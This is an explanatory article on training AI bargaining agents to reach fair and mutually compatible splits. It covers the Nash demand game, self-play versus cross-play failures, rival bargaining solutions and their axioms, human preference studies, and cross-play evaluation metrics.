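# Training bargaining agents to reach fair and mutually compatible splits

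## The demand game and how separately trained bargainers fail

In bargaining, two parties divide a gain that they can have only if they agree on how to share it. A buyer and a seller may both profit from any price within some range, but they prefer opposite ends of it, and if each insists on a price the other refuses, they make no sale. Game theorists have modelled the problem since John Nash's 1950 paper. Computer scientists have taken it up because people and companies now let software negotiate for them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to Perplexity's shopping assistant, which makes purchases for its users, and to emerging marketplaces where AI agents act for both buyer and seller. The person or organisation that trains and deploys such an agent is its *principal*.

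An agent that learns to bargain by trial and error can fail in two ways. It can settle into a stable but lopsided split with its training partner. It can also learn a way of dividing that works with that partner, but when it meets an agent that learned a different one elsewhere, both may get nothing.

### The demand game

The *Nash demand game* is the simplest model in which both things happen. Two players each name a share of a fixed pie without seeing the other's choice. If the two demands add up to no more than the pie, each player gets what they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The *disagreement point* is what each player receives without an agreement, which here is zero.

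*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) reduces the game to three demands of 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the pie. With a pie of 10, the demands are 3, 5 and 7, and the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 demands 3 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
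| **Player 1 demands 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Equal demands of 5 are one: a player who moves up to 7 gets nothing, and a player who moves down to 3 gets 3. But 7 against 3 is also an equilibrium. The player demanding 7 can only lose by asking for less, and the player demanding 3 would get nothing by asking for more. The mirror image, 3 against 7, is an equilibrium for the same reason. No other pair of fixed demands passes the test. (Players can also randomise in equilibrium, for example by demanding 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7, but then each expects only 3 on average, because they so often clash or ask for too little.)

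A selfish, rational player could make any of the three demands, because the best one depends on what the player expects the partner to demand. A demand of 3 always earns 3. A demand of 5 earns, on average, 5 times the chance that the partner demands 3 or 5, so it beats 3 only if the chance of meeting a 7 is below two fifths. A demand of 7 earns something only against a 3, so it beats 3 only if the partner demands 3 more than three sevenths of the time. Efficiency does not narrow the choice either, because all three equilibria use up the whole pie, and moving from one to another always leaves one player with less. Game theorists call such outcomes *Pareto-optimal*.

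Some theories single out one equilibrium in advance as the most plausible. Axtell and colleagues did not find these theories compelling, and instead simulated how a population of players might arrive at an equilibrium. Such a population arrives at a *convention*, one of several stable ways of dividing the pie, which works only if both sides follow it.

### What trial and error does in this game

In *reinforcement learning* an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its *policy* at any point in training is the rule it uses to choose actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that, in game theory terms, a policy is a strategy, a reward is a payoff, and an environment with one state and one step is a game played once. In the demand game a policy can be just three probabilities, one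 for each demand.

Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, built learners of this kind for the 30/50/70 game. Each learner keeps a score for each demand. After every round it reduces all three scores by 5 per cent and adds what it earned, counting the whole pie as 1, to the score of the demand it just made. It then picks its next demand at random, with each demand's odds growing exponentially with its score.

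Suppose two such learners start with a score of 2 for every demand, so that each demand has a one-in-three chance, and the steepness of the exponential is 2, as in many of Weisbuch's runs. By chance, the first learner demands 7 and the second demands 3. The first learner's score for 7 becomes 1.9 + 0.7 = 2.6 while its other scores fall to 1.9, so its chance of demanding 7 again rises from 33 to 67 per cent. The second learner's chance of demanding 3 again rises to 48 per cent. If both had demanded 7, all their scores would have fallen to 1.9 and the probabilities would not have changed.

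Simulations differ on how often accidents of this sort harden into a lopsided convention. Axtell and colleagues gave their agents arbitrary tags, comparable to eye colour, and found that one tagged group could come to demand 70 per cent from the other for very long periods, although equal division is more stable in the long run. Weisbuch, using a different learning rule, found that the unequal pattern is stable once it exists but arose only when the starting scores already leaned towards it, never from unbiased random ones. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* simulates single pairs instead of populations, with demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Each player tracks how often the partner has made each demand and gives the best reply. Selfish pairs reached the equal split in about 82 per cent of runs and each of the two unequal splits in about 9 per cent. These results may differ from Weisbuch's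 because random starting points mostly cancel out across a hundred agents but can easily favour one side in a single pair.

Unequal splits can arise without any difference in merit or bargaining power. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) gives conditions under which a learning algorithm converges to an unequal equilibrium in a bargaining game of alternating offers, even with no inequality in training data to copy. The choice of algorithm can also affect which side does better. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026), two different learning rules played a game with one equilibrium favouring each side, and they settled more often on the equilibrium that favoured one particular rule.

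### Self-play and cross-play

Developers commonly train an agent by *self-play*, in which it learns by playing with a partner that trains alongside it, often a copy of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In these games one side's gain is the other's loss, so an odd style of play does no harm as long as it wins. When two players need to coordinate, an odd style can do harm, because partners that trained together may have adapted to each other's arbitrary habits, which a separately trained partner may not share.

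The problem appears in *cross-play*, which means testing an agent with a partner from a separate training run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simple example in which robots learn to avoid collisions by swerving. Robots trained together learn to swerve to the same side, left in some runs and right in others, and never crash. Robots paired from different runs crash half the time.

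Garrido-Merchán describes a general gap between central planning and separate learning. When several joint actions are equally good, a central planner who controls both players can pick any of them. Separate learners have to settle on the same one, and knowing the value of the best outcome does not tell them which one each will pick.

Torsell's frequencies give a rough estimate of how often separately trained bargainers would fail. If player 1's agent from one run is paired with player 2's agent from another, and each keeps making the demand it ended on, their demands exactly fill the pie in about 69 per cent of pairings. In roughly 16 per cent the demands exceed the pie and both players get nothing, and in another 16 per cent they fall short and part of the pie is wasted. Nearly all of these agents had reached an equilibrium with their own training partners.

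### Lopsided splits and clashing conventions

A developer can fix either of the two failures without fixing the other. They are easy to confuse because a convention of equal division would remove both if everyone adopted it.

Suppose every developer trains its agents on the convention that the seller demands 7 and the buyer demands 3. In cross-play, any seller's agent and any buyer's agent will then split the whole pie, but the buyer will always get 3. Compatibility does not make the split fair, and may even entrench the unfairness, because a single buyer's agent that switches to demanding 5 gets zero.

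Agents that are fair in self-play can still fail with partners they didn't train with. Suppose one pair has learned to demand 5 each. Another pair plays the game repeatedly and has learned to take turns, demanding 7 and 3 in one round and 3 and 7 in the next, which also averages 5 each. When a turn-taker meets an agent that always demands 5, both get nothing in the round where the turn-taker demands 7. In the round where it demands 3, it gets 3 and the other agent gets 5, so they average 1.5 and 2.5. Two turn-takers that disagree about who goes first do worse in total. They both demand 7 in one round and get nothing, then both demand 3 in the next, for an average of 1.5 each.

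That last result gives both players the same payoff, as does every cell of the table that reads 0, 0. A developer who looked only at the gap between the two payoffs would count a total breakdown as a success.

A trained policy behaves much like a commitment made in advance. In a 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A buyer whose board has authorised at most $16,000 for a house is in a strong position if the seller knows this and has not already committed to a minimum of $19,000. If the seller has made that commitment, there is no sale, even if both would have gained from one.

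Today's language models already differ in how much they demand. Affonso ran 25 of them, from seven developers, through 38 games including the demand game. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 per cent of the pie on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Two agents that kept to the Anthropic averages would not clash, but they would leave between 18 and 36 per cent of the pie unclaimed. This is a milder kind of miscoordination, but still a loss to their principals.

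### Three kinds of coordination game

How hard it is to avoid a clash depends on how far the players' interests diverge. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three cases using a small game. Two people each choose between a Bach concert (B) and a Stravinsky concert (S), and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Older texts call this game the battle of the sexes.

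| | Pure coordination | Symmetric bargaining | Asymmetric bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose B** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Both choose S** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **They choose differently** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In *pure coordination*, the players care only about attending the same concert, not which one it is. They can still fail to coordinate, as the swerving robots do, but neither principal has a reason to resist a proposed convention.

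A *bargaining problem* has several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. It is *symmetric* if for every attainable pair of payoffs the reversed pair is also attainable. In the middle column, player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky by the same margin. The obvious fair solution is to choose between them by tossing a coin that both players can see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Without a shared coin, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike has each of them randomising privately, which gives each an expected payoff of just 1.2. Conflicts of interest seem to cause trouble even for identical agents. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same language model coordinated without communication better than a Nash-equilibrium baseline in most two-player games, but open-weight models (those whose parameters are public) did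 worse than the baseline in the battle of the sexes.

The demand game with a pie of 10 is also a symmetric bargaining problem, and a comparatively easy one, because the players can split the pie 5 and 5 without flipping a coin.

*Asymmetric* bargaining has no such obvious answer. In the right-hand column, going to Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4. Going to Stravinsky gives equal payoffs and leaves the worse-off player with more. A coin toss between the two, worth 3 and 1.5 on average, gives the largest product of the payoffs. Each of these outcomes is picked by a different respectable *bargaining solution*, a rule that selects one split from all the feasible ones.

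The demand game becomes asymmetric if each unit of pie is worth twice as much to player 1 as to player 2. The three equilibria are then worth (14, 3) if player 1 takes 7 units, (10, 5) if they divide equally, and (6, 7) if player 1 takes 3. The first has the largest total, the second has the largest product, and the third is best for the worse-off player. If player 1's developer trains for the largest total, its agent demands 7 units. If player 2's developer trains for the good of the worse-off player, its agent also demands 7 units. Both players then get nothing, even though each developer applied an impartial rule that it could defend in public.

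Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, and consider the asymmetric kind the hardest because of it. Impartial rules can still exclude some outcomes. For example, no impartial rule would favour payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10), though both are Pareto-optimal. But several defensible candidates often remain, and in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, cross-play performance fell most between agents trained on different ones.

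### Five ways to intervene in training

Developers can try to prevent lopsided splits and clashes in five main ways. They can subtract a penalty from an agent's reward whenever the players' payoffs differ. They can base each agent's reward on a score that combines both players' payoffs, instead of on its own share. They can use *other-play*, which trains an agent with copies of itself while randomly relabelling each copy's view of the game according to the game's symmetries. They can train the agent against a varied population of partners. Or they can agree with other developers on one bargaining solution before training, and train every agent to follow it.

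## Deciding which split counts as fair

A developer has to decide which split is fair before training an agent to reach it. This is easy in the demand game with a pie of 10, because an equal division treats identical players identically. It is harder when the players value the outcomes differently, and the developer then needs a bargaining solution.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the first rule for deciding which split counts as fair. The economist William Thomson, quoted in *Bargaining Solutions* (2011), writes that only Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the egalitarian solution have consistently emerged from a literature of several hundred papers. Outside this literature, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) note in *Intuitions of Compromise*, researchers in fields from decision theory to AI mostly use the simpler utilitarian rule, often without considering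 an alternative. This rule adds up everyone's payoffs and picks the largest total.

### The four rules

Suppose an outcome gives the players payoffs u₁ and u₂, and disagreement gives them d₁ and d₂. Player 1's *gain* is u₁ − d₁, and player 2's is u₂ − d₂. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also uses each player's best possible payoff. For player 1 this is m₁, the most player 1 could get from any agreement that leaves player 2 no worse off than disagreement would. Player 2's best possible payoff, m₂, is defined the same way.

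| Rule | Outcome it picks |
|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | The largest total, u₁ + u₂ |
| **Egalitarian** | The largest value of the smaller gain, min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂) |
| **Nash** | The largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | The best outcome at which (u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂) |

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) introduced the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as an alternative to Nash's. It gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain from an agreement. The egalitarian rule comes from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977).

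### One game, three answers

The asymmetric concert game shows how far fairness rules can differ. The players get (4, 1) if both go to Bach, (2, 2) if both go to Stravinsky, and nothing if they go to separate concerts. They can also mix the two concerts by tossing a weighted coin that both can see or by alternating over many evenings. If they go to Bach with probability p, player 1's expected payoff is 2 + 2p and player 2's is 2 − p.

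The total is 4 + p, which is largest when the players always go to Bach, so the utilitarian rule picks (4, 1). Player 2 always gets the smaller payoff, 2 − p, which is largest when the players never go to Bach, so the egalitarian rule picks (2, 2).

The product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), or 4 + 2p − 2p². It peaks at p = ½, so the Nash rule picks (3, 1.5), with a product of 4.5. Mixing matters here because each concert on its own has a product of 4, so without a shared coin the two would tie under the Nash rule.

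The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets payoffs in proportion to each player's best possible payoff, which is 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Player 1 should therefore get twice as much as player 2, which again happens at p = ½. Both players then get three quarters of their best.

The Nash choice lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones because all three rules belong to one family, which Moore and colleagues describe and credit to Moulin. The family has a parameter α for aversion to inequality. In the standard form, each rule maximises the sum of each player's gain raised to the power 1 − α and divided by 1 − α. Setting α to 0 gives the utilitarian rule, letting it approach 1 gives the Nash rule, and letting it grow without limit gives the egalitarian rule. In the concert game, an α of 2 gives about (2.49, 1.76). *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* contains a formal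 proof that the Nash solution leans towards the utilitarian side.

The disagreement point also matters. Suppose player 1 could spend the evening alone and get 2. The Nash rule now picks (4, 1), while the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both pick about (3.33, 1.33), so player 1 gains from having an alternative under all three. The utilitarian rule ignores the disagreement point and can pick an outcome that one player would refuse. If player 2 were the one with an alternative, worth 1.2, the largest total would still be at (4, 1), which gives player 2 less than staying away. A designer can fix this by considering only outcomes that both players prefer to disagreement, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

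### What each rule guarantees

Economists compare bargaining solutions by their *axioms*, the general properties that a good rule should arguably have. Five of them matter most here.

| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impartiality** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Pareto optimality** | Yes | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| **Independence of payoff scale** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
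| **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Resource monotonicity** | No | Yes | No | In part |

*Impartiality* means that swapping the players' positions swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else. All four rules have this property.

*Pareto optimality* means that the rule never picks an outcome if another would help one player without hurting the other. The egalitarian rule can violate this. If the best agreement gives payoffs of (3, 2) and the players can throw payoff away, requiring exactly equal gains leads to (2, 2), which wastes one unit of player 1's payoff. Stastny and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only Pareto-optimal outcomes, but a player can then lose when the players' options improve. If a new agreement giving (2.5, 2.5) becomes available, the modified rule switches to it, and player 1's payoff drops from 3 to 2.5.

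*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that removing options the players would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged. Suppose the concert hall limits the pair to Bach on at most half of their evenings. The outcome (3, 1.5) is still available, and the Nash rule still picks it. But player 1's best possible payoff has dropped from 4 to 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now picks about (2.57, 1.71).

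Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who think a bargain is fair should also be willing to agree not to consider others. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected it, and Kıbrıs reports that economists still dispute whether the unchosen alternatives are really irrelevant. Dropping the axiom also creates a practical problem for separately trained agents, because under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule two developers can arrive at different splits if they made different assumptions about extreme deals that neither expects to make.

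*Resource monotonicity* means that if the payoff from some outcome rises, nobody ends up worse off. The Nash rule can violate it. Suppose player 2 comes to like Bach more, so that Bach now pays (4, 1.4). The Nash rule then selects Bach, where the product of the payoffs is now largest, and player 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players more than they had before the change, about (3.25, 1.63).

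Stastny and colleagues list resource monotonicity as a property of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but Kıbrıs shows that the rule has only a weaker form of it. Under this rule, an improvement in the available payoffs is guaranteed not to hurt a player only if it leaves the other player's best possible payoff unchanged. If the payoffs for Stravinsky rise from (2, 2) to (2, 3), player 2's best possible payoff rises, and player 1's payoff under the rule falls from 3 to about 2.86. The same change moves the egalitarian rule's split from (2, 2) to (2.5, 2.5), so both players gain. The utilitarian rule does worst, because raising the payoffs for Stravinsky to (2, 4) would make it switch to that concert and cut player 1's payoff from 4 to 2.

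No rule can have all five properties. Nash proved that, when mixtures are available, his is the only rule with the first four, and it lacks the fifth. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that theirs is the only rule left if a designer replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with the weaker form of monotonicity. For full monotonicity, Kıbrıs gives a result from Kalai in which only the egalitarian rule is left, provided the designer accepts a weaker form of Pareto optimality and, for payoff scale, requires only that adding a constant to a player's payoffs make no difference. The designer therefore has to decide which property to give up, and the one about payoff scale often matters most.

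### Comparing payoffs between agents

Doubling all of player 2's payoffs in the original concert game changes the payoffs to (4, 2) for Bach and (2, 4) for Stravinsky, but it doesn't change either player's preferences. Player 2 still prefers Stravinsky and would still accept exactly the same gambles between the two concerts and staying at home.

| Rule | Original choice | Choice after doubling | The same choice in the original units |
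|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 4, 1 | Any mixture (every total is 6) | Anything from 4, 1 to 2, 2 |
| **Egalitarian** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 1.5 |
| **Nash** | 3, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 3, 1.5 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 3, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 3, 1.5 |

Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the players still toss a fair coin. Under the egalitarian rule, they used to go to Stravinsky every time, but now they toss a fair coin too.

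The table also shows why the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agree in this game. Doubling player 2's payoffs makes the game symmetric, and in a symmetric game any impartial, Pareto-optimal rule that picks a single outcome must pick equal payoffs, here (3, 3). A rule that ignores payoff scale must then pick the same coin toss in the original game. Nash's general proof also starts by rescaling the payoffs, so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). He then encloses all the possible outcomes in a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. Impartiality and Pareto optimality require choosing (1, 1) from the larger set, and independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the same choice from the smaller one.

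Nash ignored scale because, in his theory, a person's payoff numbers represent only which gambles that person prefers to which others, and doubling them all represents the same preferences. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack trade things such as a book, a ball and a knife. The trade with the largest product of gains gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Nash regards the scales of the two sets of numbers as arbitrary, so they don't show that Bill benefits more. Similarly, doubling all of an agent's rewards in reinforcement learning doesn't change which policy earns the most.

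The alternative is to treat payoffs as amounts of something real. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, places this distinction at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat payoffs as numbers with no meaning of their own, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions give them a concrete one, such as willingness to pay. A developer who adopts the egalitarian rule must therefore specify how much of one principal's payoff equals a given amount of the other's. Thomson remarks that requiring this comparison can be a desirable feature or a limitation, depending on the context.

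In the demand game, the choice of rule can change the split considerably. Suppose again that each unit is worth twice as much to player 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give each player 5 units. The egalitarian rule, with mixtures allowed, gives player 1 an average of 3⅓ units and player 2 an average of 6⅔, so that both get a payoff of 6⅔. Whether that is fairer depends on whether player 1 really benefits twice as much from each unit or its developer just used larger numbers for its payoffs.

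Rules that depend on the scale of payoffs also give developers a reason to misstate it. If player 2's developer triples the original payoffs in the concert game, Bach gives (4, 3) and Stravinsky gives (2, 6). The utilitarian rule now selects Stravinsky, player 2's favourite. The egalitarian rule shifts towards Bach, and player 2's expected payoff is only 1.2 in the original units. A developer therefore benefits from overstating its player's payoffs under the utilitarian rule and understating them under the egalitarian rule.

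The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are immune to this trick, but some other kinds of misreporting still work because both rules depend on attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country joining the European Union and negotiating the tariff it will charge on imports from the Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If both sides' payoffs change linearly with the tariff, both rules set it at half the maximum. If the country is more averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule sets the tariff at a third of the maximum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at 38 per cent. Each side therefore gains by acting less averse to risk than it is.

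Something similar happens to learning agents that follow no fairness rule. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues trained two agents to divide a grid by claiming cells. If one agent stepped on a cell the other had claimed, the game ended and both received a penalty. Agents trained to avoid bad outcomes tended to get smaller shares.

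Choosing a fair split is much easier when the two sides can exchange money. Nash shows that if both sides can pay each other, and value money in proportion to the amount, his solution gives them equal profits. The egalitarian rule gives the same answer if the developers measure payoffs in money. An agent negotiating a price for a company may be close to this case, but one bargaining over working hours or medical appointments probably isn't.

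### Why the rules agree in symmetric games

In a symmetric game, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all pick equal expected payoffs. If one outcome pays (a, b), another pays (b, a), and a fair coin toss between them gives each player an expected payoff of (a + b)/2. The coin toss has the same total payoff as either outcome. Unless a and b are equal, it also has a larger minimum payoff, and the product of its payoffs is larger by (a − b)²/4. Both players also have the same best possible payoff, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses to set their shares.

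The utilitarian rule never ranks the equal outcome below another, but it may rank others just as high. In the demand game with a pie of 10, every exact split adds up to 10, so the rule excludes only outcomes that waste some of the pie. The equal split has a higher minimum than a split of 7 and 3 (5 against 3) and a higher product (25 against 21), but the same total. A developer who rewards agents only for their joint total therefore gives them no reason to prefer 5 and 5 to 7 and 3. As a simple remedy, Kıbrıs mentions choosing the midpoint of all the tied outcomes.

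### Normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues define normative disagreement as independent training on inconsistent *welfare functions*, formulas that score an outcome by combining the payoffs of all players. In their 2021 working draft, they test whether this does damage by combining player 1's part in the outcome that one welfare function picks with player 2's part in the outcome that another picks, and checking whether the combination wastes payoff.

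In the original concert game, a utilitarian player 1 goes to Bach and an egalitarian player 2 goes to Stravinsky, so both get nothing. If player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 follows the Nash rule by tossing a coin, they meet at Bach half the time, for expected payoffs of 2 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. A Nash agent and a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent that share a coin toss always choose the same concert, because both rules pick the same mixture in this game. Developers can therefore disagree about principles without harm as long as those principles lead to the same split.

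Agents can also end up favouring incompatible splits without anyone having chosen a principle for them. For their draft paper, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained 40 pairs on a repeated version of the concert game with LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. LOLA uses no welfare function, but most pairs settled close to (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), the outcomes that the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules pick. Average payoffs were 2.69 and 1.34 when agents played the partners they had trained with (self-play), and 1.30 and 0.70 when they played agents from other pairs (cross-play). When the researchers did choose the principles, agents trained for the largest total got nothing with agents trained on a score that penalised inequality.

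Two developers can choose the same fairness rule and still train agents that clash. If both adopt the egalitarian rule but one counts player 2's payoffs double, one agent expects Stravinsky every time and the other expects a coin toss. The developers can also disagree about what each side would get without a deal. Stastny and colleagues add that agents may follow the same principle but hold different beliefs about the world.

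### Which rule people prefer

According to the working draft, the experimental evidence on which fairness rule most people accept is inconclusive, and the results of two other studies conflict. This makes it hard for a developer to choose a rule based on how widely it is accepted.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo bargain over 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. Each pair had five minutes to chat and exchange proposals. The farms differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily egg production was taxed and how many hens each side would get without a deal, which made 12 bargaining situations. Participants could work out both sides' earnings from any deal.

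The most common agreement gave both sides equal earnings. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted the results poorly, and the researchers rejected independence of payoff scale. In five of the 12 situations, equal earnings left one person with less than they would have had without a deal, yet a significant fraction of pairs still chose them. Such agreements became rare only when they would have cost one side at least 62 per cent of what it could have had by walking away. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, likewise call it a recurring puzzle that people in bargaining experiments use their advantages less than theory predicts.

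Moore and colleagues asked people to judge compromises between other people. Participants imagined that their local health department was considering three proposals, each with different benefits for three equally large groups, and picked the best compromise. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The utilitarian rule ranks the first higher because its benefits have the larger sum, 203 against 153. The Nash rule ranks the second higher because the product of its benefits is about 13 times as large. When the two rules disagreed, people strongly preferred the Nash choice. Language models, including GPT-4, differed from people in ways the researchers considered important, so a developer should be wary of asking a model which compromise people would want.

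The scenario with the $51 cuts does not distinguish the Nash rule from the egalitarian rule, because both favor the equal proposal, which is also best for the worst-off group. Other experiments count against the egalitarian rule. Moore and colleagues cite work by Bruner and by Frohlich and co-authors in which participants preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst-off person.

Together, these studies' results seem to rank the rules in a circle, with equality ahead of Nash, Nash ahead of the utilitarian rule, and the utilitarian rule ahead of the egalitarian one. The tasks differed enough to explain this. The bargainers in Paris and Tokyo divided money for themselves and could see what the other side would earn, which makes equality easy to spot and hard to argue against. The participants in Moore and colleagues' study had no stake in the outcome and compared benefits that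 included waiting times and years of life as well as money. The case for equal payoffs is therefore strongest where both principals care about money, and much weaker where no common unit exists.

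## Measuring fairness, compatibility and exploitability

A developer who has chosen a target split should run the same tests before and after changing the agents' training. The tests have to show whether agents from separate training runs can reach agreement with each other, how equally they share the gain, and how much a stubborn or cunning partner can get them to concede.

### The cross-play matrix

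To test compatibility, the developer trains the agents several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. Each run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. The developer then pairs every player 1 policy with every player 2 policy and records each pair's average payoffs in a table called the *cross-play matrix*.

Suppose four runs of the demand game end as follows. In runs A and B both players demand 5. In run C player 1 demands 7 and player 2 demands 3, and in run D these demands are reversed.

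| | Player 2 from A (5) | Player 2 from B (5) | Player 2 from C (3) | Player 2 from D (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from A (5)** | **5, 5** | 5, 5 | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 from B (5)** | 5, 5 | **5, 5** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 from C (7)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **7, 3** | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 from D (3)** | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | **3, 7** |

The diagonal, in bold, shows self-play, and every pair on it shares out the whole pie. The other 12 cells show cross-play. Two use the whole pie, five leave some of it unclaimed and five end in breakdown. The average payoff per player drops from 5 in self-play to about 2.4 in cross-play. Researchers usually report this difference as the gap between self-play and cross-play.

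The individual cells contain more information than the averages. Runs A and B form a block of compatible policies, and *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses such blocks to identify the conventions in a population of agents. Player 1 from run D never has a breakdown, but only because it always asks for the minimum. The diagonal averages exactly 5 for each player, although half the runs ended in a lopsided split.

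Averages can also hide breakdowns. If 60 per cent of an agent's partners demand 5 and the rest demand 7, an agent that always demands 5 earns 3 on average. An agent that always demands 3 earns the same average, but the one demanding 5 earns nothing in two games out of five. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a failure rate beside the average score.

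Four runs are too few in practice. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which tests agents in a cooperative cooking game, uses ten runs and 500 episodes per cell. More episodes don't make up for too few runs, because each run may settle on its own convention. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, warn against treating the cells as independent observations. In the matrix above, each run appears in six of the 12 cross-play cells, so one odd run affects half of them. Wolski and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from pairings in which each run appears only once per implementation.

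### Scoring the outcomes

The simplest measure of inequality is the gap between the two payoffs, |u₁ − u₂|. Across runs, the developer should calculate each pair's gap before averaging. The diagonal above then has an average gap of 2, whereas the gap between the average payoffs would be zero. Within a repeated game, the developer should average each agent's payoffs before calculating the gap, because two agents that take turns receiving 7 and 3 have a gap of 4 in every round but none over the whole game. Stastny and colleagues use a compromise, measuring the gap between running totals that give older rewards less weight.

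Because the gap ignores breakdowns, it is smaller in cross-play in this matrix, at 0.67 against 2, and has to be reported with a measure of joint success. The worse-off player's payoff does account for breakdowns, since it is 5 for an equal split, 3 for a lopsided one and 0 for a breakdown. However, like the egalitarian rule, it requires the two players' payoffs to be comparable.

Comparing joint success across different games is harder, because the games have different payoffs and the developers may disagree about what counts as success. Stastny and colleagues handle both problems with a *normalised score*. They take a set W of welfare functions, and score a pair of policies π as

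score(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [w* − w(π_d)]

Here w(π) is the welfare the pair achieves, w(π_d) is the welfare when cooperation fails, and w* is the highest welfare any pair could achieve. Each welfare function thus gives 0 for failure and 1 for its own ideal outcome, and the score is the highest of these values.

Taking the best result avoids deciding in advance which rule is fair. In the asymmetric concert game, let W contain the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. The largest possible total payoff is 5, and the largest possible minimum payoff is 2.

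| Payoffs | Total, divided by 5 | Smaller payoff, divided by 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4, 1** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **2, 2** | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| **3, 1.5** | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| **0, 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair at (2, 2) would lose points under a purely utilitarian score, and the pair at (4, 1) would lose points under a purely egalitarian one, even though each pair cooperated perfectly under a different principle. The coin toss at (3, 1.5) scores 0.9 only because W lacks the Nash rule, and adding that rule would raise the score to 1. Since adding a rule can never lower a score, the developer should finalize W before looking at the results.

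A high score means that the agents cooperated in some defensible way, but not necessarily that they shared fairly, so the developer still needs the measure of inequality. In the demand game, for example, a split of 7 and 3 has the largest possible total, so it scores 1 whenever W includes the utilitarian rule.

### Two tests of exploitability

A player's *fair share* is what the target split gives it, which is 5 in the demand game. *Exploitability* is how far a partner can push the agent below that share, either by adapting to the agent or by committing to a demand first.

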